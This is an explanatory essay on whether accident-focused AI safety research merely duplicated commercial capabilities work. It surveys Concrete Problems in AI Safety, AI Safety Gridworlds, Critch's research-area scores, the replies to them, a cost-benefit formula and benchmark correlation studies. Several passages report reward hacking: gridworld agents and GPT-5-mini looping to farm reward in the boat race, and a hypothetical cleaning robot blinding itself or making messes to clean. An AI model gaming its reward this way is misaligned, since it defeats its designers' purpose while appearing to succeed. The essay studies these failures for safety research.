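# Was accident-focused AI safety research capabilities work that industry would have done anyway?

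## What accident-focused safety research was

Accident-focused AI safety research studies why machine-learning systems behave in harmful ways that nobody intended, and how to prevent it. The programme dates from June 2016, when Amodei, Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five research problems they judged ready for experiments on the systems of the time. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Critics later argued that companies would have done most of this research anyway, because it made AI more capable and easier to sell.

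Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from poor design of real-world AI systems. In the typical case, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. The definition excludes deliberate misuse. They listed attacks on AI systems, and attacks that people carry out with them, as separate topics alongside privacy and fairness. The definition applies at any scale, so it would cover both a photo application that mislabels people and a hypothetical superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal.

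### Rewards, policies and distribution shift

Some of the five problems arise only in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error. The learning system, or agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A reward function R gives the reward R(s, a) for each state s and action a. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training gradually changes the policy to increase the total reward.

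In this process, the designers express what they want through the reward function, and anything they leave out of it does not count. Other kinds of machine learning have an equivalent called the objective function, which is the score that training is meant to improve. For a speech recogniser, this might be the share of words it gets right.

Speech recognition also offers a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. In Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016), an interview for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei, who had worked on speech at the Chinese company Baidu, described recognisers trained on unaccented American speech with a clean background. They did very well on that kind of speech and terribly on accented or noisy speech. Such systems are often highly confident in their wrong answers.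 Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems that often perform well under distribution shift and that detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person.

### The five problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorted safety problems by where a design goes wrong and illustrated each with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
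|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is too costly to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The system behaves badly while learning, or has learned too little | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
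| The system behaves badly while learning, or has learned too little | Robustness to distribution shift | Use harsh factory-floor chemicals in the office |

Side effects can occur when a reward omits things the designer cares about. If a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it has no incentive to avoid damaging anything else in the room. The designer can subtract reward for breaking a vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no list covers every case. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment. The simplest option penalizes the distance between the present state and the starting state, but this would give the robot a reason to resist changes that other people make. A better option compares the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. However, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since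 a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a heavy box may do damage.

Reward hacking happens when an objective has a loophole that lets some easy behaviour score well while defeating the purpose. For example, a robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans can make new messes to clean. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that such cases have general causes and do not simply reflect careless design. One cause is partial information. A robot that earns reward for seeing no dirt can raise its score by seeing less. Another is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. The amount of bleach used may track cleanliness under ordinary conditions, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain.

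Scalable oversight concerns objectives that a designer could evaluate correctly, but that take too much time or effort to evaluate often. For example, an office-cleaning robot could learn what to throw away by asking everyone about every object, but this would take up their whole day. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward in only a fraction of episodes, such as a random tenth, but is evaluated on all of them. To do well, it has to find easily available signals that predict the real reward and learn when those signals stop being reliable. Later work on learning from human feedback is also a form of scalable oversight research.

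Research on safe exploration deals with agents that learn about unfamiliar actions by trying them, when some of those trials can destroy the machine. Designers of a robot helicopter can hard-code a manoeuvre that takes over near the ground. This works as long as the dangers are few and the designers know them in advance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considered this unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

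In 2016, research on some of these problems was much further along than on others. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five, and for distribution shift they could draw on a large body of work in statistics and econometrics. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking, and described their own proposals there as preliminary. So even if others were already hard at work on safe exploration, we could infer little from that about side effects. The problems also have different causes, so a judgement about one needs a separate argument before it can be applied to another.

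### AI Safety Gridworlds

The 2016 paper proposed experiments but reported none of its own. In November 2017 a group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a set of test environments. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), a post for general readers, described them as part of a recent shift in technical safety research from mostly theoretical work towards empirical testing.

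*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents nine environments, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time, and in several of the grids it earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses one point per step. Every environment also has a performance function, which scores how well the agent does what the designers want, including doing it safely. The agent never observes this score.

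The problems fall into two classes. In a specification problem, the two functions differ, so an agent can earn high reward and still behave badly. In a robustness problem, they are identical, but some other feature of the environment makes the reward hard to obtain. Side effects and reward hacking are specification problems, while safe exploration and distribution shift are robustness problems. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight because they found it harder to express as a grid.

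The boat race is a specification problem. The agent is meant to sail clockwise around a track and gets three points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. It can collect the same reward by stepping back and forth over one tile, but the hidden performance function counts progress around the track. In the side-effects grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down is quicker but leaves it stuck in a corner, while pushing it right takes longer but can be undone. The hidden performance function subtracts ten points for a box in a corner. The lava world tests robustness. The agent learns a route past a lake of lava and then faces a version in which the safe crossing has moved by one cell.

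Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per environment. Both learned to move back and forth in the boat race and to push the box into the corner. In the altered lava world their average scores were −78.5 and −72.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava. Both learned to reach the goal on an island grid, but each stepped into the water more than a hundred times while learning, although the task was to stay dry then too.

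"AI Safety Gridworlds" judged agents on its specification problems by a score they could not see. This may seem unfair, and the paper conceded that the algorithms it tested had no mechanism for handling these problems. It defended the hidden score on the grounds that designers of real systems often fail to write down everything they care about, and that an agent could still learn the missing part, for example from human feedback on other situations.

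Leike and colleagues also argued that safety researchers should probably give specification problems higher priority than robustness problems. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so maximizing reward already pushes towards solving robustness problems, but it gives the agent no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This argument is about the agent's incentives. A company that sells the agent may have different ones, since customers may notice a faulty objective even when the agent has no reason to repair it.

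A later test with language models fits the division only in part. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grids to text and ran four models on them without task-specific training. None was among the strongest available that year. All four nearly solved the island grid, but they did no learning there, so the result cannot show that they explore safely while learning. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the old back-and-forth loop, while a version of Qwen3 built for step-by-step reasoning completed laps. Some of the failures occurred because the prompts did not state the task. When another Qwen3 model was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, still well below the reasoning model's 48. All four models did badly in the lava world, a robustness problem. Çağatan and Zhao traced errors by GPT-5-mini there to unreliable judgement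 of positions on the grid, so the low scores may be due more to difficulty reading the map than to distribution shift.

### The case for practical framing

Public discussion of AI accidents before 2016 focused on superintelligent machines with the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues thought such scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion and could make it speculative and imprecise. They preferred to start from general faults of existing methods, which they expected to matter more as agents became more autonomous and worked in more complex environments. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called the five problems minor at present but important for future systems.

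In a more personal account, Amodei told Conn that brittle speech systems had worried him first. Then, at Google, he saw the consequences when a photo classifier labelled Black people as gorillas, and his interest grew as reinforcement learning moved into robots and the control of data centres. The machine-learning literature he found on such failures was scattered across applications. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned from outside the field about machines smarter than humans, and thought their work stimulating but too far from anything he could test. He wanted a middle ground with an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a fault, tests for it and revises the idea. He said many of the extreme scenarios looked like the same problems in a far more powerful system, and he hoped that work on present systems would help researchers understand them.

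The framing won over some sceptics. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly disputed the long-term worries, told a reporter that "these are the right people asking the right questions."

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also tied safety to usefulness, which is where the later criticism starts. It said that understanding these problems better would help researchers succeed in building "increasingly useful, relevant, and important AI systems". It also said that semi-supervised reinforcement learning would probably help reinforcement learning in general, "independent of its relevance to safety". In its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI hoped that safety collaborations would let everyone "build better machine learning systems". Amodei told Conn that nobody would sell a cleaning robot that asked its owner about every object, because the questions would destroy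 its economic value.

These remarks show that the authors expected practical benefits, but not that anyone else would have done the research, or done it as soon. The paper also gives a reason for doubt. Amodei and colleagues observed that engineers could handle many current safety problems with ad hoc fixes, but they wanted general methods because they expected such fixes to fail for more autonomous systems. A company with a product to ship might well have used the ad hoc fixes without developing general methods.

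The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, chose its problems differently. It studied idealized agents that reason far better than any existing system, and sought a formal theory of them before anyone built one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked, for example, how an agent should form beliefs about a world that includes the agent itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced a further agenda closer to machine learning, said that the older agenda started from the least understood long-term problems, while "Concrete Problems" started from those most applicable to present systems. The topics still overlapped, and MIRI matched side effects, reward hacking, oversight and distribution shift to items on its own lists. The sharper difference was that Soares and Fallenstein excluded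 problems that ordinary AI research might solve and tools that would help build intelligent systems in general, while Amodei and his co-authors did not.

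## The argument, premise by premise

Critics of accident-focused research usually make three claims together. The first is that the research advances capabilities, making AI more useful and bringing more powerful systems sooner. The second is that industry would have done the research anyway. The third is that even complete success would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and they lead to different conclusions.

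Suppose safety researchers find a general way to stop household robots from breaking things. Robots could then do more jobs in more homes, so the research would advance capabilities. But this would not show that manufacturers would have found the method themselves, since they might have made do with padded arms and a list of fragile objects. Nor would it show that the method is irrelevant to catastrophes, since, unlike padding, it might also restrain a much more powerful system.

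Some critics conclude from these claims that the research has no differential benefit, meaning that it leaves the world no safer than it would otherwise have been. Others conclude that it does net harm. This harsher conclusion also requires the premise, often unstated, that faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely, for example because governments have less time to agree on rules.

| Claims a critic accepts | What follows |
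|---|---|
| The research advances capabilities | Some harm, if faster progress is dangerous, and perhaps some benefit. The balance is open. |
| Industry would have done the same work at the same time | No differential benefit, and no harm either |
| Success would not reduce catastrophic risk | No differential benefit |
| The research advances capabilities, and success would not reduce catastrophic risk | Net harm, if faster progress is dangerous and industry would not have done the work just as soon |
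| The research advances capabilities, and industry would have done it somewhat later | A smaller benefit and a smaller harm. The balance depends on timing. |
| All three | No differential benefit, and harm only to the extent that safety researchers got there before industry |

If industry would have done the work anyway, that weakens the case that safety researchers caused harm as well as the case that they did good. If a company would have published the same method in the same month, they deserve neither credit nor blame for its effects. To show harm, a critic has to argue that safety researchers made the method available sooner, and must then accept that any benefits came sooner too.

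Harmless research can still be a poor choice. Few people work on catastrophic risk, and someone who repeats what a company is about to do could have worked on a problem that no company will work on. This objection requires only that industry would have done the research anyway, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that the research did net harm.

### Scores for ten research areas

Andrew Critch gave the fullest statement of the criticism in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). The post advises students and established researchers who want to reduce existential risk on which areas to enter. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and had earlier worked at MIRI. He based the post mostly on two years of work on a research agenda he wrote with the AI researcher David Krueger.

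Critch rated ten existing research areas on several scales, each out of ten. His score for helpfulness to existential safety depends on what people are likely to do with an area's results, whatever their motives, so harmful uses lower it. His neglect score compares an area's technical progress with the progress he thinks it needs, so even a fashionable topic can score high if much remains undone. He scored each area's neglect for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030.

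He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had formed his views with essentially no deference to other researchers. The scores are best read as one informed person's opinion. The table shows six of the ten areas.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
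| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness means reliable behaviour under distribution shift, and preference learning is another name for reward learning. Agent foundations covers the kind of theory MIRI pursued. Interpretability research tries to make a system's reasoning understandable to people, and computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions. The list includes two of the five problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", distribution shift and side effects. It has no separate entries for safe exploration or reward hacking, so the scores do not cover the whole programme.

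### Commercial reasons

Critch argued that technology companies cannot sell AI products that fail as soon as conditions change. He wrote that "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on" robustness that the topic has never been especially neglected and is unlikely to become so. He expected companies to use progress in robustness mainly to deploy more AI faster. He also thought that robustness researchers seldom reflect on society and human values, and so tend not to see the consequences of the technology they help build.

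His one exception was reinforcement learning, where he said robustness had been somewhat neglected, and he partly credited the growth of AI safety research for the improvement since 2015. This concession matters for replaceability because, by a leading critic's account, safety researchers in at least one subfield did work that others had been slow to take up.

Advertising plays the same role in Critch's account of preference learning. Advertisers have always needed to know what people want, and he expected companies to use the research to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use or advertisements they want to click. He acknowledged that applying preference learning to reinforcement learning was fairly new, but said this was because there had been little activity in reinforcement learning before. He predicted that if another kind of training replaced reinforcement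 learning, preference learning would soon be applied to that too.

This argument moves quickly from one technique to a harder one. An advertiser predicts which of several messages a person will click on, and can check within seconds. A researcher who trains an agent from human judgements has to use a limited number of them to build a reward that also covers behaviour nobody has yet seen. Industry's long interest in preferences makes it likely that someone would have tackled this harder task eventually, but it is weak evidence of when.

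Critch scored side-effect minimization higher because he saw two uses for it. It can prevent accidents, in which a system botches a task for the people it serves, and externalities, which are harms to anyone else. Owners notice accidents and will spend money to prevent them, while much of the harm from an externality falls on people who are not customers. Critch considered externalities the more important use, but he gave the area a moderate score because most of the research so far dealt with accidents.

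Critch further divided externalities into those caused by one system acting alone and those that arise when several systems or organizations interact. Courts find it easier to punish harm when one party is clearly responsible. Once companies can handle the harms they are liable for, they can sell their products legally, and the harms from interaction remain. He therefore expected side effects to stay fairly neglected up to 2030.

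Critch's concern with interaction also underlies his view that success in robustness or preference learning would do little about existential risk. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he described existential risk as a problem with many parties whose aims interfere with one another, and one that may play out over years. By contrast, he thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had captured safety in the ordinary sense of preventing acute harm at a particular place and time. He suggested reading that paper while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and said it still reads perfectly well.

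The exercise shows that someone with no interest in extinction could accept the 2016 programme, but not that the programme is useless against extinction. Critch did not offer it as a criticism. He said in the same Future of Life Institute interview that almost any page of the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein could be read as being about personal assistants or domestic robots. Yet that agenda left out problems that ordinary AI research might solve, so a paper can be read this way whether or not industry would have done the work.

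### How far the scores depend on replaceability

Critch's two main scores, helpfulness and neglect, measure different things, and interpretability shows this most clearly. Critch expected its neglect to fall from 8/10 to 2/10 by 2030, because companies would want to understand their own systems to develop products faster, but he still gave it 8/10 for helpfulness. He gave agent foundations the highest neglect scores of all ten areas but only 3/10 for helpfulness, partly because people could misuse its results.

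The 1/10 scores for robustness and preference learning therefore rest on a judgement about the results' effects on the world, not on commercial interest alone. If that judgement is wrong, strong commercial incentives would mean only that industry will produce something valuable, and safety researchers might still do good by producing it sooner or better.

This judgement in turn follows from Critch's view that technical research helps most by preparing for what he called governance demands. These are social and political pressures on companies, such as the demand that AI be fair. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary technique is ten years away, but regulators can insist on the technique if researchers have already published it. Critch rated interpretability and social choice highly because he thought they would make such demands realistic.

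A single helpfulness score also doesn't distinguish "no benefit" from "net harm". In a later review of Critch's post, a commenter called Raemon pointed out that a low score could mean that an area does little, or that it does a lot of both good and harm. Critch explained in a reply that he did not want people to fear robustness research for hastening AI, and meant only that contributions to it had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate. His position on robustness is therefore close to "no differential benefit". He was harsher about preference learning and extended the criticism to alignment research in general, arguing that faster deployment leaves less time for international treaties.

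### Replies from other researchers

In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the assumption that better robustness only brings deployment forward. The assumption holds if a company releases a system as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed level, because research then changes the release date but not how reliable the released system is. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, for example by releasing a system when its reliability and speed add up to some total. More reliable methods would then make the released system more reliable and somewhat slower.

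To illustrate the difference, suppose a system's reliability and speed each start at zero and rise by one point a month, and safety research adds ten points to reliability at the beginning.

| Rule for release | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Release when reliability reaches 50 | Month 50, with reliability 50 | Month 40, with reliability 50 |
| Release when reliability and speed add up to 100 | Month 50, with reliability 50 | Month 45, with reliability 55 |

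Under the first rule, all of the research goes into an earlier release, while under the second, half of it goes into a safer product instead. Critch replied that reliability so dominates real deployment decisions that he could treat it as the only factor, and that robustness progress "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier". Neither of them gave evidence about how companies decide. Companies probably differ, since one that needs a regulator's approval may face something like a fixed threshold, while one that sells a writing assistant can trade reliability against speed and price.

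Another commenter under Critch's post, Nisan, argued that commercial incentives would be too weak. He was responding to the extension of the argument to alignment, but his point applies equally to robustness. A product can pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits while still being capable of actions that nobody wants and that threaten everyone. Nisan said he would accept the criticism if he thought products that met this commercial standard would also be safe enough to avoid the end of the world. He didn't think they would be, and concluded that the free market might not supply enough alignment.

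Rohin Shah, who summarized the post for an alignment newsletter, had a different objection. He read Critch as saying that existing incentives would mostly take care of robustness and preference learning but that governance would be much harder, and he rejected that ranking. He said they might agree on how strong the incentives are. Shah had estimated that if nobody intervened out of concern for the long-term future, there was a 10% chance of an existentially bad outcome from AI systems that do not try to do what people want. His main reason for this estimate was that the incentives to prevent such failures are strong. He may have differed from Critch mainly in being more optimistic that society would handle governance without special effort.

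By Shah's estimate, a lot of risk can remain even when incentives are strong. If ordinary incentives remove most of a risk but leave a 10% chance of catastrophe, further work on the rest could be very valuable. A critic therefore has to show more than that industry will do most of the work. They also have to show that the remaining risk is small in absolute terms, or that safety research would not reduce it.

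Shah also argued that robustness and preference learning score better on Critch's own test of governance demands. Most such demands are vague, such as a demand that a system be fair. To meet one, engineers need a way to train a system towards behaviour that people can recognize but cannot define in a formula, which is the goal of much preference-learning research. The behaviour must also persist in new situations, which is the goal of robustness research. Shah expected the two together to meet some demands within a decade, such as that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

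This reply is persuasive because it relies on the same standard as the low scores. If a regulator needs both techniques to enforce fairness, Critch's scores of 6/10 for fairness research and 1/10 for each technique seem inconsistent. Critch could answer that companies will supply the techniques anyway. William_S, another commenter, thought fairness and social choice would probably need preference learning, and said he could accept that other incentives would produce it. But the objection to preference learning would then rest on its replaceability rather than on what its success would achieve.

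Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted the test. In a comment on Critch's post, he noted that such companies already have to document every step of development for a regulator, who can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could require the same of powerful AI systems without any advance in interpretability. Holtman therefore gave interpretability, fairness and accountability research a lower priority than Critch did.

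### What "industry would do it anyway" could mean

The claim has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

On the simplest reading, industry would have done the same work later, so the safety researchers' contribution was to get it done sooner. If they did it five years sooner, people have five more years to find out where the method fails and to start on the next problem, and companies have five more years to make any commercial use of it. If many laboratories are already pursuing the method, the difference may be only a few months, and both effects are smaller.

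Industry might instead have produced a different version, such as an ad hoc fix in place of a general method. The same customer might be satisfied with either a filter that blocks a list of forbidden outputs or a method that changes a model's goals. If the two would behave differently in a much more capable system, the existence of the filter does not show that industry would have produced the method. On the other hand, safety researchers may write elaborate papers about a problem that a simple fix would have solved just as well.

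On the remaining reading, industry would do the work only up to the reliability that customers pay for. Critch's calculation in his discussion of agent foundations shows how far short this might fall. He imagined a million occasions on which an AI system takes an action that could have grave consequences, such as taking over a task or upgrading another system. To be just 55% sure that none of them ends in disaster, people would need to be about 99.99994% sure, on average, that each one is safe. If the occasions are independent, this allows 0.6 expected failures in a million.

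A product that works 99.99% of the time might satisfy most of its buyers, yet it would fail about a hundred times in a million uses. If each failure costs the company a refund, paying refunds may be cheaper than fixing the fault. That failure rate is far too high when a single failure could be catastrophic. Companies have good reason to raise reliability from 99% to 99.99%, but much less reason to go further, especially when the worst harm would fall on people other than their customers.

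Robustness research might matter most for catastrophic risk in the gap between these two levels of reliability. Critch's distinction between accidents and externalities supports this, although he used it to criticize accident research. He also described the problem in terms of distribution shift, asking how anyone can know that an operation is safe a million times when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting and the setting keeps changing. He saw this as a reason to study robustness as part of one's education. Christiano replied that finding such assurance is basically the goal of robustness research, and that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that its developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training.

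The reply describes the goal correctly, but most published work might still aim at average scores. A critic can accept that extreme reliability matters but deny that typical robustness papers bring it closer. The three readings require different evidence. The first depends on when companies began similar work, the second on how their methods compare with those of safety researchers, and the third on whether commercial products still fail in rare but serious cases.

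### The neutral-or-harmful dilemma

Replaceability seems to imply that safety research does no good when it also advances capabilities. If others would have done the work anyway, it made no difference. If they would not have, the safety researchers are responsible for the advance in capabilities, so the work was harmful.

Neither half of this dilemma holds as it stands. The first half depends on reading "would have happened anyway" as "would have happened at the same time and in the same form". Most discoveries in science and engineering would have been made eventually, and a discoverer usually contributes by making them sooner or in a different way. The same reasoning implies that a company building ever larger AI models does nothing to hasten AI, since a competitor would have built them later, and few critics of safety research would accept that conclusion.

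The second half moves from "has a harmful effect" to "is harmful on balance". Nearly every activity has some bad effects, so one has to weigh them against the good ones. A method that nobody else would have found may advance capabilities slightly and reduce catastrophic risk a great deal. The conclusion follows only if success would not reduce risk, which is a separate claim.

The dilemma has a sounder form. The more certain it is that industry would have had a method in time, the less the method itself adds to safety, and the more the case for the research depends on what people gained by having it early. If they learned little from the head start, even a slight acceleration of dangerous AI could outweigh the benefit. A simple formula shows which quantities determine whether this is true of a given piece of research.

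### An illustrative model

Let V be the net value of a piece of safety research, measured in percentage points of catastrophic risk removed:

V = (1 − p)r + L − cd

Here p is the chance that, without the safety researchers, industry would have had the method before anyone built the systems that need it. The method removes r points of risk if it is available. The research gets credit for that reduction only if industry would have been late, which gives the term (1 − p)r. L is the value of what people learn from having the method early. The last term is the harm done by the research, where d is the number of days sooner that dangerous AI arrives because of it, and c is the risk added by each of those days.

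All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the method would remove 1 percentage point of risk, each day of acceleration adds 0.005 points, and people learn nothing from having the method early.

| | p | d | Benefit, (1 − p)r | Cost, cd | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research that is probably replaceable and speeds AI up slightly | 0.95 | 3 days | 0.05 | 0.015 | +0.035 |
| Research that is almost certainly replaceable and speeds AI up more | 0.99 | 14 days | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.06 |

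In the first case, the research is worth doing even though industry would very probably have had the method in time. A 5% chance of being without something valuable outweighs three days of acceleration, and V would stay positive up to ten days. In the second case, the break-even point is two days, so fourteen days of acceleration make the research harmful. L would have to be at least 0.06 points to make up the loss.

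Each of the three claims concerns a different variable in the formula. If the research advances capabilities, d is usually above zero. If industry would have done it anyway, p is close to 1. If success would not reduce catastrophic risk, r is close to zero. When p is exactly 1 or r is exactly zero, the first term is zero and V equals L − cd. The research is then harmful if the harm from acceleration exceeds the value of what people learn from the head start, and neutral if there is no acceleration and no learning.

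The second case combines a very high p with a fairly large d, which should be less common than it looks. When industry is almost certain to have a method in time, it is usually because several companies want it and are already close to it. Safety researchers can then bring it forward only a little, and a method that arrives slightly early has little chance to speed up anything else. So a critic who argues that a method was bound to appear is usually also giving a reason to think that its early appearance did little damage.

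The tendency has exceptions, because p and d depend on different intervals. Suppose companies would have found a method in ten years, and the systems that need it are twenty years away. Then p is close to 1, because industry would have had the method in time. Safety researchers who publish it today still bring it forward by a decade, and companies could use that decade to earn money and build stronger systems. This is the most plausible way for this research to do net harm. It requires a method that is commercially valuable now, that companies had overlooked for years, and that nobody needs for safety until much later.

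The formula also treats a method as something industry either has or lacks. If companies stop at the reliability their customers pay for, the benefit should be divided into parts. Suppose that 0.8 of the 1 point comes from ordinary reliability, which industry would supply with a probability of 0.99, and the other 0.2 comes from reliability in rare and extreme cases, which industry would supply with a probability of only 0.5. The expected benefit that industry would not have supplied is then 0.008 + 0.1, or 0.108 points. Even with fourteen days of acceleration, V changes from negative to +0.038, although the method's total benefit is still 1 point and industry would still have supplied most of it.

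People also disagree about c. Critch's worry about treaties implies that c is positive, because each day of acceleration leaves one less day to prepare. Others think that holding AI back temporarily may only make later progress faster and more abrupt, or that researchers won't be able to do most useful safety work until they have more advanced systems to study. On those views, c could be close to zero for some kinds of acceleration, and the case for net harm would fail even if the other claims were true.

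Most of these quantities can't be observed directly. The capabilities claim is the easiest to examine, since researchers have measured how closely safety scores follow general capabilities. For RLHF, some people have guessed the number of days or weeks. The risk that a method will remove, however, depends on systems that do not exist yet. The post *a note about differential technological development* discusses researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by pointing to its other effects. One commenter replied that such reasoning can reach any conclusion, because most of the ways in which research could help alignment have not happened yet, and that people will want to conclude that their own work is good on balance. A critic who wants to conclude that the work is bad on balance could use the same reasoning.

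A positive V also doesn't show that a researcher should work on robustness. If robustness research is worth 0.035 points and the same person could produce 0.2 points by working on something that no company will pay for, the formula leaves out the larger benefit they give up by choosing robustness. Critch wrote for people facing this choice, and his neglect scores are most useful for it. Robustness research may compare better in a company's research department, where the realistic alternative may be capabilities work with no safety benefit.

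## Measuring whether safety work differs from capabilities work

Researchers have tried two ways of measuring whether safety work advances capabilities. They can apply a safety method to a model and record what else changes, or they can compare many finished models and see whether the more capable ones also do better on safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, helped develop both approaches.

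### Differential progress and externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) supplied the vocabulary for this distinction in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They used "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments. They thought greater intelligence could help or harm safety, since a more capable model may foresee an accident but can also do more damage.

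Suppose researchers want to improve model A's score on a safety metric. They might produce model B, which scores better and is no more capable, or model C, which scores better but is also more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika called model C's added capability a capabilities externality. Model B is a clear improvement, while model C may or may not be safer overall. Differential safety progress is the improvement in safety beyond what general progress in capabilities would have brought.

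Their rule for choosing research is that researchers should measure how much a method improves its safety metric, then measure its effect on a proxy for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The method should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

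Their worked example was anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike those a model was trained on so that a person can step in. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress simply by switching to a more accurate classifier. Some methods performed above this trend, which is differential progress. Extending the trend to perfect classification accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88%, while guessing gives 50%.

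Hendrycks and Mazeika were warier of reward learning. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns their preferences about summaries or computer code also becomes more capable. They suggested modelling more lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty, and advised safety researchers to leave accuracy to others.

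They considered the objection that some safety problems require more capable models to study. They replied that plenty of other problems can be worked on now, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build the stronger models. This reply depends on others building those models anyway, which also weakens the case that safety researchers would do harm by building them.

The rule is practical because it tests one method at a time, by comparing results with and without it. But it can't detect an externality that appears later, when other people build on the idea. A training method might leave every benchmark score unchanged and still lead to a product that attracts billions in investment.

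### From benchmark scores to a correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study based on an idea from Hendrycks, examined benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title refers to presenting gains in capabilities as gains in safety, which a company can do if a "safety" score rises whenever it trains a bigger model.

They began with 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. They tested each group on twelve capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. The scores form a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.

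The next step was principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. The weights form a vector called the first principal component, PC₁, and each model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by those weights:

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This component explained 78.3% of the variance among base models and 70.8% among chat models, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others.

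Finally, Ren and colleagues reversed the scales of safety benchmarks where necessary so that higher meant safer, and computed each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capabilities score. This correlation compares how the two scores rank the models, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. It runs from −100%, when the rankings are opposite, to 100%, when they are identical. They also computed correlations with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, for the 21 chat models they had estimates for.

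Five invented models show the arithmetic.

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Truthfulness test | Attack-resistance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 28 | −2.12 | 25 | 80 |
| B | 48 | 40 | −0.35 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 64 | 36 | 0.00 | 60 | 50 |
| D | 56 | 44 | 0.35 | 50 | 90 |
| E | 80 | 52 | 2.12 | 70 | 70 |

The knowledge test has a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 16, and the maths test has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. Model D is therefore average in knowledge and half a standard deviation above average in maths. Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, the first component weights them equally, at 1/√2 each. Model D scores (0 + 0.5)/√2 = 0.35 on this component, which explains 92.5% of the variance.

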